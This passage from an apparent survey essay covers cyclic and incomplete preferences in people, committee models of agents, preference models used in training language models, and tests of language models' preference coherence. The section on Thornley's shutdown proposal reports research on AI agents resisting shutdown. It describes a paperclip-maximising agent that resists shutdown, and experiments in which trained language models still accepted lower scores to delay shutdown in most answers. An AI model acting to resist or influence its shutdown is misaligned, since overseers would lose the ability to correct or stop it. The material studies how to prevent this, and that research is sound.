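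Alós-Ferrer and colleagues try to end this stalemate by considering how long each choice took. They rely on the well-established findings that when people strongly prefer one of two options, they choose faster and are less likely to choose against their preference. Fast choices are therefore a better guide to preference than slow ones.

For each pair, the method compares how often a person chose X and how often she chose Y within a given time. Let Q(X,t) be the share of all her trials with this pair on which she chose X within time t. For example, if she chose X on 60% of the trials, and half of those choices took two seconds or less, then Q(X,t) is 0.3 at two seconds. She strictly prefers X if Q(X,t) is never below Q(Y,t) and is above it for at least one t. The researchers prove that this conclusion holds for any distribution of noise, as long as the noise averages zero and a stronger preference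 at the moment of choice always means a faster choice.

The adviser on campus shows how this rules out random rankings. On Mondays and Fridays, when she picks A over B, A is only one place above B in her ranking. On Wednesdays B comes first and A last. If each place in the ranking makes the same difference to her, she prefers B on Wednesdays more strongly than she prefers A on the other days, so her choices of B are the fastest. B is then ahead among choices made within a short time limit, and the method doesn't count her as preferring A. The same holds for any mixture of transitive preferences with utilities. The differences u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) always add up to zero, so their averages also add up to zero and can't all be positive.

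Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments on choices between lotteries. In one, 60 participants made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 participants made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. Two people from the scanner experiment illustrate the method. They chose between lotteries that paid $500, $475, $450, $425 or $400, with chances of winning that rose from 29% to 41% as the prize fell.

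| Participant | Cyclic majorities | Result of the time test |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | $500 over $475 (55%), $475 over $450 (80%), $450 over $500 (60%) | does not establish the third preference |
| 27 | $400 over $425 (65%), $425 over $450 (90%), $450 over $400 (60%) | establishes all three |

Both violate weak stochastic transitivity, but only participant 27 counts as having a cyclic preference. The method could establish every preference in 21% of the possible cycles of options in the larger experiment and 54% in the scanner experiment. Of these possible cycles, an average of 19% per person in the larger experiment and 14% in the scanner experiment were genuine cycles by this test. Individual rates ranged from 2% to 40% in the larger experiment and from 0% to 50% in the scanner experiment.

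The most frequent cycles resemble participant 27's. People accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for slightly better odds, and then accepted much worse odds to get the large prize back. Tversky's participants did the opposite, choosing the larger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better odds between the extremes. In both patterns, small sacrifices add up to one the person won't accept, so the general account of distorted differences fits them better than Tversky's particular threshold rule does.

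This is the strongest evidence so far that some people have cyclic preferences, because it rules out a very wide class of transitive models at once. But it depends on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If a person chooses quickly when she thinks about prizes, because they are easy to compare, and slowly when she thinks about odds, her speed would reflect the ease of the comparison rather than the strength of her preference. The theorem also concerns true choice probabilities, which an experiment can only estimate. In the scanner experiment, a 60% majority was 12 choices to 8, so a few different choices would have reversed it.

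### Options as wholes or dimension by dimension

Tversky suggested that people are more likely to be transitive if they score each option as a whole than if they compare options one dimension at a time. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (Psychological Review, July 2026) tests this in three experiments, one of them a preregistered replication. The researchers put each choice on a single display and varied how easily people could combine the features of each option. They applied the kind of test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommended.

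There were some violations of transitivity even by this strict standard, but people were transitive much more often when the display made it easy to take in each option as a whole. Individuals varied widely, and models of random choice based on two simple rules of thumb explained the violations.

Because the researchers changed the presentation themselves, their result is evidence about what causes cycles, which none of the reanalyses could provide. It also makes it doubtful that people have a fixed rate of intransitivity. Tversky showed prizes as numbers and odds as slices of a disc, which encourages people to compare prizes with prizes. He might have found fewer cycles if he had shown the same gambles in another format.

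### Why experiments cannot settle what is rational

If Alós-Ferrer and colleagues are right, transitivity is not true of people's preferences in general. Rationality may still require it, just as a sum has a correct answer even if many people consistently get it wrong. Even if everyone's preferences were transitive, that would not show that rationality requires transitivity. The money-pump argument and the replies to it don't depend on how many people have cyclic preferences.

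How people respond once they see their own cycle would be more relevant. Tversky's participants apparently thought preferences should be transitive, since they were so sure that theirs were. This suggests they would have regarded a cycle as a mistake, but they had only heard the requirement explained and had not had to decide which choice to give up. Someone who understood the cycle, as Baumann imagines Fred doing, might still stand by all three preferences, though a critic could call that stubborn.

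If preferences are dispositions to choose, a person who consistently chooses in a cycle has cyclic preferences. But if preferences are judgements about which option is better, her choices may cycle without her judging that each gamble is better than the next. This can happen when a display draws her attention to the prize in one comparison and the odds in another.

Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, thinks there are several useful concepts of rationality, rather than one true theory that determines whether transitivity is correct. In his view, whether a model should include transitivity depends on the model's purpose. This is sensible advice for economists, who may want transitive preferences in a model of a market and cyclic ones in a model of how people respond to a salesman, but it is less helpful to someone who has found a cycle in her own preferences and has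 to choose.

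## Modelling an agent that has several values

A model of an agent with several values must specify how those values combine. Using a single utility function assumes that the agent has settled exchange rates between them. Using a set of utility functions leaves some pairs of options unranked, and using a preference relation that allows cycles drops the assumption that the options form an order. The choice of model affects which trades the agent is predicted to accept and what an observer can learn from the agent's choices.

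### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that prefers pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and likes pizza with both toppings best. If it has a pizza with just one topping, it won't swap for the other topping, even for free, so it isn't indifferent between them. No series of swaps can lead it back to a pizza it gave up, because it only swaps for something it prefers.

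Wentworth represents this agent as a committee of two. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and each vetoes any swap they consider worse. Both accept a swap from plain cheese to either topping, but one of them always vetoes a swap between the toppings. The committee follows the unanimity rule, with each member representing one dimension, so the smallest committee that fits an agent has as many members as the order dimension of the agent's preferences.

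Assigning each pizza a single number could also respect all the agent's preferences, whether pepperoni or mushrooms gets the higher number. Wentworth objects that this assumes a hidden preference between the two, when the agent is really disposed to keep whichever it has.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Each trader may maximise utility, but the market as a whole generally has no utility function, because what it buys at given prices depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among the traders. No trader will give wealth away, so the market has no preference between distributions. Wentworth suggests that people may also behave like committees. A committee that fits someone's choices is not evidence that her mind has separate parts, since some committee fits any transitive strict preferences over a finite set of options.

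### Why the members might give up their vetoes

The AI researcher Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth to change his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a committee does better if its members make a contract before any offers arrive. In their example, the two of them are the members. Both give plain cheese a utility of 0 and sausage a utility of 4, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

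| Member | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| John | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so their committee can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose the committee is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If it has mushroom, someone will offer anchovy, and if it has anchovy, someone will offer pepperoni. With both vetoes, the committee keeps the topping it started with, which gives David an average utility of 2 and John an average of 1.5. If they agree in advance not to use these vetoes, the committee ends up with anchovy or pepperoni, and David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. The chance of anchovy is still one half, so the contract only replaces mushroom with pepperoni.

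The same contract can hurt a member if the odds are different. If the committee starts with anchovy three times in four, David's average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with a probability of only 1/3. The chance of anchovy then stays at 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 chance moves from mushroom to pepperoni, as before. Each member gains 0.25 on average.

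If David loses his veto in the lottery, the committee has the complete ranking sausage ≻ pepperoni ≻ anchovy ≻ mushroom ≻ cheese. If he keeps it, the only gap left is between pepperoni and anchovy. Those two compare the same way with every other topping, so a utility function can assign them equal utility. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but has a gap between each of them and a third option, as in the small-improvement argument. They conclude that agents with such gaps have an incentive to complete their preferences.

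They also point out weaknesses in the argument. It requires the members to agree about which offers are likely, and it assumes that they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer, or evolution, could adjust an agent's preferences beforehand, even if the agent is short-sighted. They also challenge economists, most of whom deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser. If those economists are right, someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts. But the cost of arranging them could also explain why nobody has.

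### Planning without a permanent ranking

An agent can make the same gain without a contract if it compares whole plans, as Petersen's rule requires. In the example with even odds, it has four plans.

| Plan | David's average | John's average | Ranking that fits the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 2 | 1.5 | none |
| Accept both swaps | 2.5 | 2 | pepperoni ≻ anchovy ≻ mushroom |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 | anchovy ≻ pepperoni ≻ mushroom |
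| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 | pepperoni ≻ mushroom ≻ anchovy |

Refusing both swaps is the only plan that is worse than another for both members, so it is the only one the agent must avoid. Each of the other three plans fits some complete ranking, and in that sense Wentworth and Lorell are right about how the agent will behave within one series of offers. But the agent's preferences don't favour any of these rankings over the others, and it may follow a different one next time. The example therefore shows that the agent should coordinate its choices, not that it should adopt a permanent ranking. The difference matters less if the agent makes a single plan for its whole life.

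Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, rejects the assumption that an agent with a gap in its preferences keeps what it has, since some choices may have no obvious status quo. On his definition, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random. He also denies that money pumps give an agent a reason to complete its preferences, because the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call sticking to a plan in this way irrational, but Thornley replies that a designer only needs it to be possible. This is a good answer if the designer can train the agent to stick to its plans, though other parts of the training might still push the agent towards a fixed ranking.

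### Majority committees

Suppose a third member joins David and John and ranks mushroom ≻ anchovy ≻ pepperoni. If every member has a veto, the committee has a preferential gap between every two toppings and keeps whichever topping it gets first. If the committee decides by majority, David and the new member prefer anchovy to pepperoni, David and John prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and John and the new member prefer mushroom to anchovy. The committee's preferences then form a cycle, which leaves it open to a money pump.

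A veto committee avoids cycles, but the more members it has, the fewer swaps they all accept. A majority committee with an odd number of members always reaches a decision if nobody is indifferent.

In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, one reader suggested that majority or plurality decisions might describe the human mind better. Another answered that a mind may only look like a committee with vetoes because, on any given decision, some members are strong enough to block it. But cycles become possible again if different members can block different decisions. In the pizza example, each of the three members opposes a different step of the cycle. If none of them is strong enough to block that step, the committee's choices form a cycle.

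### Incomplete preferences as a way to keep AI agents from resisting shutdown

Thornley wants to give AI agents incomplete preferences. An agent that can achieve more by running for longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it were indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to either would make it prefer that one, so it might resist shutdown or seek it. If its preferences were incomplete, it could lack a preference between the two runs without being indifferent, and a small improvement to either need not create one.

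Thornley set out the idea in *The shutdown problem* (2024) and now calls it Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters until it shuts down. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are.

In practice, an agent can usually change only the chances of an early or late shutdown. Thornley considers an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

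| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (0.1) | 2 paperclips (0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. But whenever the shutdown comes, allowing it yields one paperclip more than resisting. Resisting therefore means giving up a paperclip to make one running time more likely than another. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give up anything to shift the chances between outcomes if it has no preference among them, just as a customer with no favourite flavour won't bribe an ice-cream seller to rig a prize wheel. An agent with no preference among running times therefore allows the shutdown, even though nobody has given it good goals.

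The agent can still invest for the future. Under some further conditions, it maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. Suppose one action earns its user $1 immediately, and another earns $3 later if the agent is still running. The first action earns $1 whether the run is short or long, which adds up to $2 over the two cases. The second earns nothing in the short run and $3 in the long one, which adds up to $3, so the agent invests.

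Thornley discusses two exceptions. The agent might block shutdown by accident, for instance by building its factory on top of the off button. It might also regard surviving after resistance as evidence that it is powerful. If resisting and surviving meant 10 paperclips instead of 2, allowing shutdown would no longer be better at both lengths. Thornley expects such an agent to put little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, this low-effort resistance raises the agent's chance of a late shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. But his reply works only if low-effort resistance is ineffective.

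*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley, Roman, Ziakas and colleagues, 2025) tests a training method for this on simple agents that move around a grid. The method reduces an agent's reward when it repeats a trajectory length it has already chosen. The agents learned to vary the length while still pursuing their goals effectively at each length.

Cullen, Garland, Roman and colleagues (2026) extended the method to language models in *Towards shutdownable agents*. They reran those experiments in October 2026 after finding that the order of the options had partly caused their earlier results. They trained four models on written scenarios in which a model chooses when it will be shut down and how well to do a task. They then tested whether the models would accept a lower score at every shutdown time to make a later shutdown more likely. In one scenario, doing so cut the score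 from 3 to 1 for an early shutdown and from 9 to 7 for a late one, but raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5.

The table gives the share of answers that paid to influence shutdown. The comparison models had the same training with an ordinary reward.

| Model | Ordinary reward | POST training | Ordinary reward, small gain | POST training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
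| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training clearly had an effect, and it didn't just make the answers more random. The models nearly always influenced shutdown when doing so raised their score at some shutdown time and lowered it at none, and they almost never accepted a lower score for an earlier shutdown. But in the main test, all four still accepted a lower score to influence shutdown in most of their answers. The models were also only asked what they would choose, and had no real means of resisting.

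The main objection is that neutrality makes an agent forgo large gains. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a grid in which an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

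Thornley answers such comparisons by saying that the agent makes no mistake, because it doesn't prefer a long trajectory with more coins to a short one with fewer. That defends the agent's consistency, but its users may well prefer the extra coins. The measure of usefulness in these experiments doesn't count those missed coins, because it compares an agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Users can limit the loss by deciding themselves how long the agent runs. Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how likely capable agents are to resist shutdown otherwise, and Thorstad thinks the evidence on that is still weak.

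*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) arrives at incomplete preferences in a different way, by treating shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy the preferences that a person communicates to it.

### What one score per option hides

So far the agent's values have been known. An observer who has to infer them from choices usually gives each option a single score. In the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, the probability of choosing X over Y depends only on the difference between their scores:

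P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y))).

AI developers often fit this model to people's choices between a language model's answers, then train the language model to give answers with high scores. But as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out, these scores, like a utility function, can't represent a cycle.

Suppose an observer asks the three-member pizza committee about each pair of toppings 90 times, and a random member answers each time. On average, anchovy beats pepperoni 60 to 30, pepperoni beats mushroom 60 to 30, and mushroom beats anchovy 60 to 30. The scores fit best when each topping's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each topping wins 60 + 30 = 90 times, and equal scores predict 45 + 45 = 90 wins, so the model gives all three the same score. It then predicts even odds for every pair, although the real odds are two to one. It would give the same scores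 to someone who picks at random because they are indifferent between the toppings or have gaps between them.

If some preferences in the cycle are stronger than others, the model can get the direction of a preference wrong. For example, someone might choose pepperoni over mushroom 90% of the time, anchovy over pepperoni 60% of the time, and mushroom over anchovy 60% of the time.

| Choice | Observed | Predicted from scores |
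|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni over mushroom | 90% | 70% |
| Anchovy over pepperoni | 60% | 40% |
| Mushroom over anchovy | 60% | 40% |

Pepperoni beats mushroom so often that it gets the highest score and mushroom gets the lowest. These scores reverse two of the three preferences.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that scores can reproduce the choice probabilities exactly if and only if the logarithms of the odds for each step add up to zero around every cycle of options. The committee fails this test because each step has odds of two to one, so the sum is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.1. The test is stricter than transitivity. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 60% of the time, has transitive majorities but fails it. Passing doesn't show that the scores measure what a person values, because choices that reflect a consistent bias, such as one towards familiar formats,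 can also pass.

### Models that allow cycles

One remedy is to represent each option as a vector instead of a single number. The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* builds on, does this and gives each pair a score that changes sign when the options swap places. In two dimensions, the score for X = (x₁, x₂) against Y = (y₁, y₂) can be x₁y₂ − x₂y₁. If every option has 1 as its second number, this reduces to x₁ − y₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, give each option the same positive score against the next, forming a cycle. With a length of about 0.9, they reproduce the committee's two-to-one odds.

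Another approach keeps the single scores and adds a cyclic part. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics, to separate the two parts. In the uneven example, the logarithms of the odds around the cycle are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 3. The cyclic part is their average, 1 per step. Subtracting it leaves 1.2, −0.6 and −0.6, which match the differences between scores of 0.6 for pepperoni, 0 for anchovy and −0.6 for mushroom. The two parts reproduce the choices exactly, and their sizes show how much a ranking alone would miss.

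Better predictions don't determine which option to choose from a cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which treats the problem as a game in which two players each try to offer the preferred answer. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to comparing AI agents, and lets the result vary with the task or the user. The solution is a maximal lottery, which no other lottery beats on average. In the uneven example, it picks anchovy with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Pepperoni has the highest score, but anchovy gets the largest share because the margin between the other two toppings is the widest.

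All these models give up transitivity but keep completeness. They give each pair of options a positive, negative or zero score, so they can't distinguish a gap in the agent's preferences from a tie. A set of utility functions instead keeps transitivity and gives up completeness, so it can represent gaps but not cycles.

Pairwise choices also can't always show whose preferences a model describes. The committee's two-to-one odds could come from three people with different transitive rankings, or from one person with a cyclic preference who sometimes chooses against it. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, when people differ, an observer needs rankings of three or more options to identify the mix of preferences. If each committee member ranked all three toppings, the observer would see three different rankings, none of them cyclic.

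## Tests of completeness and transitivity in language models

Language models are convenient subjects for experiments on preference because a researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times, each time with no memory of its earlier answers. It is harder to establish what those answers are evidence of.

Much of the recent work builds on a test that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues published in *Utility Engineering* (February 2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or saving a child from a terminal illness. They asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to reply only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, then swapped the order of the outcomes and asked again. They treated the share of answers favouring an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

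"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested transitivity in 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by drawing random sets of three outcomes and calculating the chance that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The chance fell as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each preference. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

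The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the larger models don't answer at random. But most sets of three random outcomes are easy to rank, and cycles are most likely among options that are nearly tied, so random sets test transitivity only weakly.

### Why a forced choice cannot reveal a gap

A model that must answer "A" or "B" will pick one even if it ranks the two options equally or has no ranking of them. Mazeika and colleagues used a model's confidence as a proxy for completeness, and found that larger models more often favoured the same outcome regardless of which was listed first. But an agent that is indifferent between two options has still ranked them, so a model's preferences can be complete even when its confidence is low.

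In one of their examples, GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a model expresses indifference by answering "A" in both orders. In support, they show that utility functions fit better when such answers count as an even split. But a preferential gap would also produce an even split, and even with such a gap, a large enough change in the sum could settle the choice.

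Small increases in the sum would distinguish between the two explanations. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders whether the sum was $2,800 or $3,200, but always chose $3,200 over $2,800, a gap would be the natural explanation. The only amount between $1,000 and $10,000 in the published example is $3,000.

Other researchers' measures of completeness are no better at detecting gaps. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments. Their index of completeness is the probability that a model answers with one of the labels on the menu, so a model that picked between the labels at random would get a perfect score.

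In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) let models answer "Indifferent" as well as choose one of the options. They count a violation of completeness if the answer changes with the order of the options, or if the model calls the options incomparable. This test is closer to the definition of completeness, but the prompt doesn't offer "incomparable" as an answer, so a model can give it only by disobeying its instructions. GPT-4o's answers on the car, which Mazeika and colleagues count as indifference, would violate completeness under this test.

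*Mind the Gap* (January 2026) reported on 24 models that could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing an option. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen3 8B mostly chose "Depends". Forced choices therefore hide a good deal of neutrality. But "Depends" need not indicate a gap in a model's preferences, because the answer may be a response to a question that leaves out something important, as in Hausman's example of coffee and beer.

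A model that never declines to answer may still have incomplete preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (August 2026) describes a task in which models apply a given set of preferences that leaves some bundles unranked. In one check, two models answered correctly whenever the preferences settled the comparison, but almost never replied "can't decide" when the preferences left it open. These preferences were not the models' own, but a model that misses gaps in the preferences it is given may also miss gaps in its own.

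### Whether models respond consistently to improvements

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, June 2026) is a reply to Mazeika and colleagues. It takes 100 outcomes from their study and adds three better and three worse versions of each, so that each outcome becomes a seven-step ladder. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. If a model prefers an outcome A to another outcome, B, it should also prefer an improved version, A+, to B. If it prefers B to A+ instead, its preferences form the cycle A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A+.

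Each model compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times per pair, with the order reversed half the time. Ajayi and colleagues call a model's answers monotonic for a given ladder and fixed outcome if the model never chooses a better step less often than a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, answers were monotonic in only 59.5% of cases on average. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. *Incoherent Values?* gives the example of GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which had to choose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator from death. At two points on the ladder, making the person happier made the model less likely to choose the person's happiness over saving the alligator.

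Six of the models took the test both with and without writing out their reasoning before they answered.

| Model | Monotonic without reasoning | Monotonic with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Size didn't help consistently, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as an assistant, scored lowest, at 10.1%.

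A model fails this measure if it chooses one step 18 times out of 20 and the next step 17 times, even though it clearly prefers both to the fixed outcome. So the 40.5% of cases that failed are not all cycles. A model also passes if it gives the same answer at every step, which will happen whenever the fixed outcome is much better or much worse than the whole ladder. This probably helped Claude Opus 4.6. With reasoning, it had the highest score, but only 58% of its results showed a statistically significant trend, the lowest share of any model, so at least 22% of its results were monotonic without a clear trend. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, which may have given it a further advantage.

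Gaps in a model's preferences could also cause some of the failures, since an agent with no ranking between a person's happiness and an alligator's life might choose differently on different occasions without having cyclic preferences. The failures are evidence against a complete and transitive ordering with little noise, but they don't show which requirement the models violate.

However, the models were not answering at random. For about 95% of the ladders, knowing the step helped predict choices the researchers had set aside. Mazeika and colleagues may therefore be right that larger models have fewer cycles among random outcomes, even if size does not predict performance well on this harder test.

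### Tversky's gambles for Llama models

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with methods from research on people. They used three of Tversky's sets of gambles and two newer ones, and wrote each question in six formats. For example, the chance of winning could be written as 7/24 or 29.17%. Each model chose 20 times from each pair in each format, with the order of the two gambles reversed half the time, which made 60,000 choices in all.

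The researchers compared two models of transitive choice, weak stochastic transitivity and random transitive rankings, each with a model that allows any pattern of choices. Of the 600 comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence of intransitivity, ten against random rankings and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from versions trained for conversation or for following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred in the format that combined percentages with dollar signs, although this doesn't change what a gamble is worth.

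A model can easily pass this test without considering what the gambles offer, so the small number of violations doesn't show that the models have transitive preferences. A model that always picked whichever gamble came first would choose each gamble in a pair 10 times out of 20, a pattern that random rankings explain perfectly. The base models, which had no violations, may have ignored what the gambles offered.

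Describing a model with random rankings also means treating it as having several orderings instead of one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) favours this kind of description.

### The effect of reasoning, and of larger menus

Tak and colleagues tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in January 2026. For transitivity, they asked models about every pair in a set of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth at the cost of a life, and staying silent at the cost of a life. Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that didn't. Prompts and internal adjustments that induced emotions such as fear or anger made models modestly less likely to satisfy the axioms.

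Reasoning may improve consistency by changing how models compare options. The reasoning models tended to choose the option with the highest expected value, even without being told to. A model that calculates an expected value for each gamble is scoring each option as a whole, in Tversky's terms, so it can't produce a cycle unless it makes a mistake. This would explain the improvement without assuming that reasoning uncovers values the model already had.

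The written reasoning also shows how unclear an answer's meaning can be. When Qwen3 4B had to choose between $20 and $30, it first wrote that it has no preferences and cannot receive money. It raised the possibility that the question was a test and concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", but then answered "B", the $30.

Choosing by an ordering requires more than transitivity. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, the models' rankings of investments were almost perfectly transitive. But moving an option to a different place on the menu, or adding a third investment that was plainly worse, could change how much a model favoured the option. These shifts affected the strength of a preference more than its direction, so they changed choices only when two options were nearly tied.

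Upadhyay's *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?* (2026) found larger effects when four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 mini) recommended films. The models violated transitivity in 5–13% of cases. They violated Sen's property α in 37–65%, by choosing one film from a long list and then a different one from a shorter list that still included the first. A model can therefore choose fairly consistently between pairs of films and still not follow any fixed ranking when it chooses from longer lists.

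### Models as judges

Inconsistent preferences have practical effects when developers use one language model to judge other models' answers. A common method is to compare every model with the same baseline model and rank them by how often the judge prefers their answers to the baseline's. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this method on AlpacaEval, a popular set of instructions for such comparisons.

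Xu and colleagues asked a judge to compare three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the verdicts were intransitive for 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart in quality, and for 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% whatever the gap in quality. That is not far below the rate coin tosses would give, and Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. The order in which the judge saw the answers also mattered. For stronger judges, averaging the verdicts from both orders reduced intransitivity by 17–44% compared with choosing an order at random.

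The choice of baseline changed the ranking. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred each model's answers to the baseline's.

| Baseline | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 72% |

GPT-4o ranks above another model when both are compared with Llama 3 70B, but below it when both are compared with Claude 3 Opus. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in these overall win rates, so a ranking can depend on the baseline even when the majorities are transitive. If one score per model explained every win rate, as in the Bradley-Terry model, a model that did better than another against one baseline would do better against all of them.

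Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and then fitting Bradley-Terry scores. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, from 95.0% to 96.4%. The rankings also no longer depend on a single opponent.

### Using the axioms in training

In *Revealed Rationality* (latest version August 2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes using requirements like transitivity to train models as well as to test them. Andrews starts from theorems stating that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if some objective explains them. A developer can check whether a model's answers to invented problems satisfy these axioms, even without knowing the right answers.

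For preferences, he uses a theorem by Sydney Afriat about purchases. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread.

| Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | The model buys | Cost of its other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 2 apples and 4 loaves | $8 |
| $2 | $1 | 4 apples and 2 loaves | $8 |

Each time, the model spends all $10 on one bundle when it could have bought the other for $8. If it prefers more food to less, its choices imply that it prefers each bundle to the other. Afriat's index measures this inconsistency by counting a bundle as affordable only if it costs less than some fraction of the budget. The contradiction disappears when the fraction falls to 0.8, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A model whose choices fit a utility function gets no penalty.

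Andrews proposes similar penalties for inconsistent probabilities, and for choices that no combination of beliefs and utilities could explain. He would give the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because different roles need not have the same preferences. He would also penalise the model for changing its answer when only the wording of a question changes.

Existing models might easily pass the simpler tests. Andrews reports that in a 2023 experiment GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's index, better than people in comparable experiments. But that experiment used only two goods and relatively few budgets, so the model had little opportunity to make inconsistent choices.

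A model with gaps in its preferences can avoid the penalty if it settles the gaps consistently, so a perfect score doesn't establish completeness. A model that settles them differently on different occasions would incur a penalty, and training would push it towards behaving as if its preferences were complete. A developer who also adopted Thornley's shutdown proposal would have to exempt choices between early and late shutdown from the penalty. Andrews stresses that consistency doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the objective that explains a model's choices could be terrible.

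### What consistent answers are evidence of

Since order and format affect the models' answers, these preferences might be an artefact of the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the same questions in seven languages, with different wordings and labels, and with typing errors. The resulting utilities were highly correlated, so the wording alone can't account for the models' overall rankings, though it has more influence on close comparisons.

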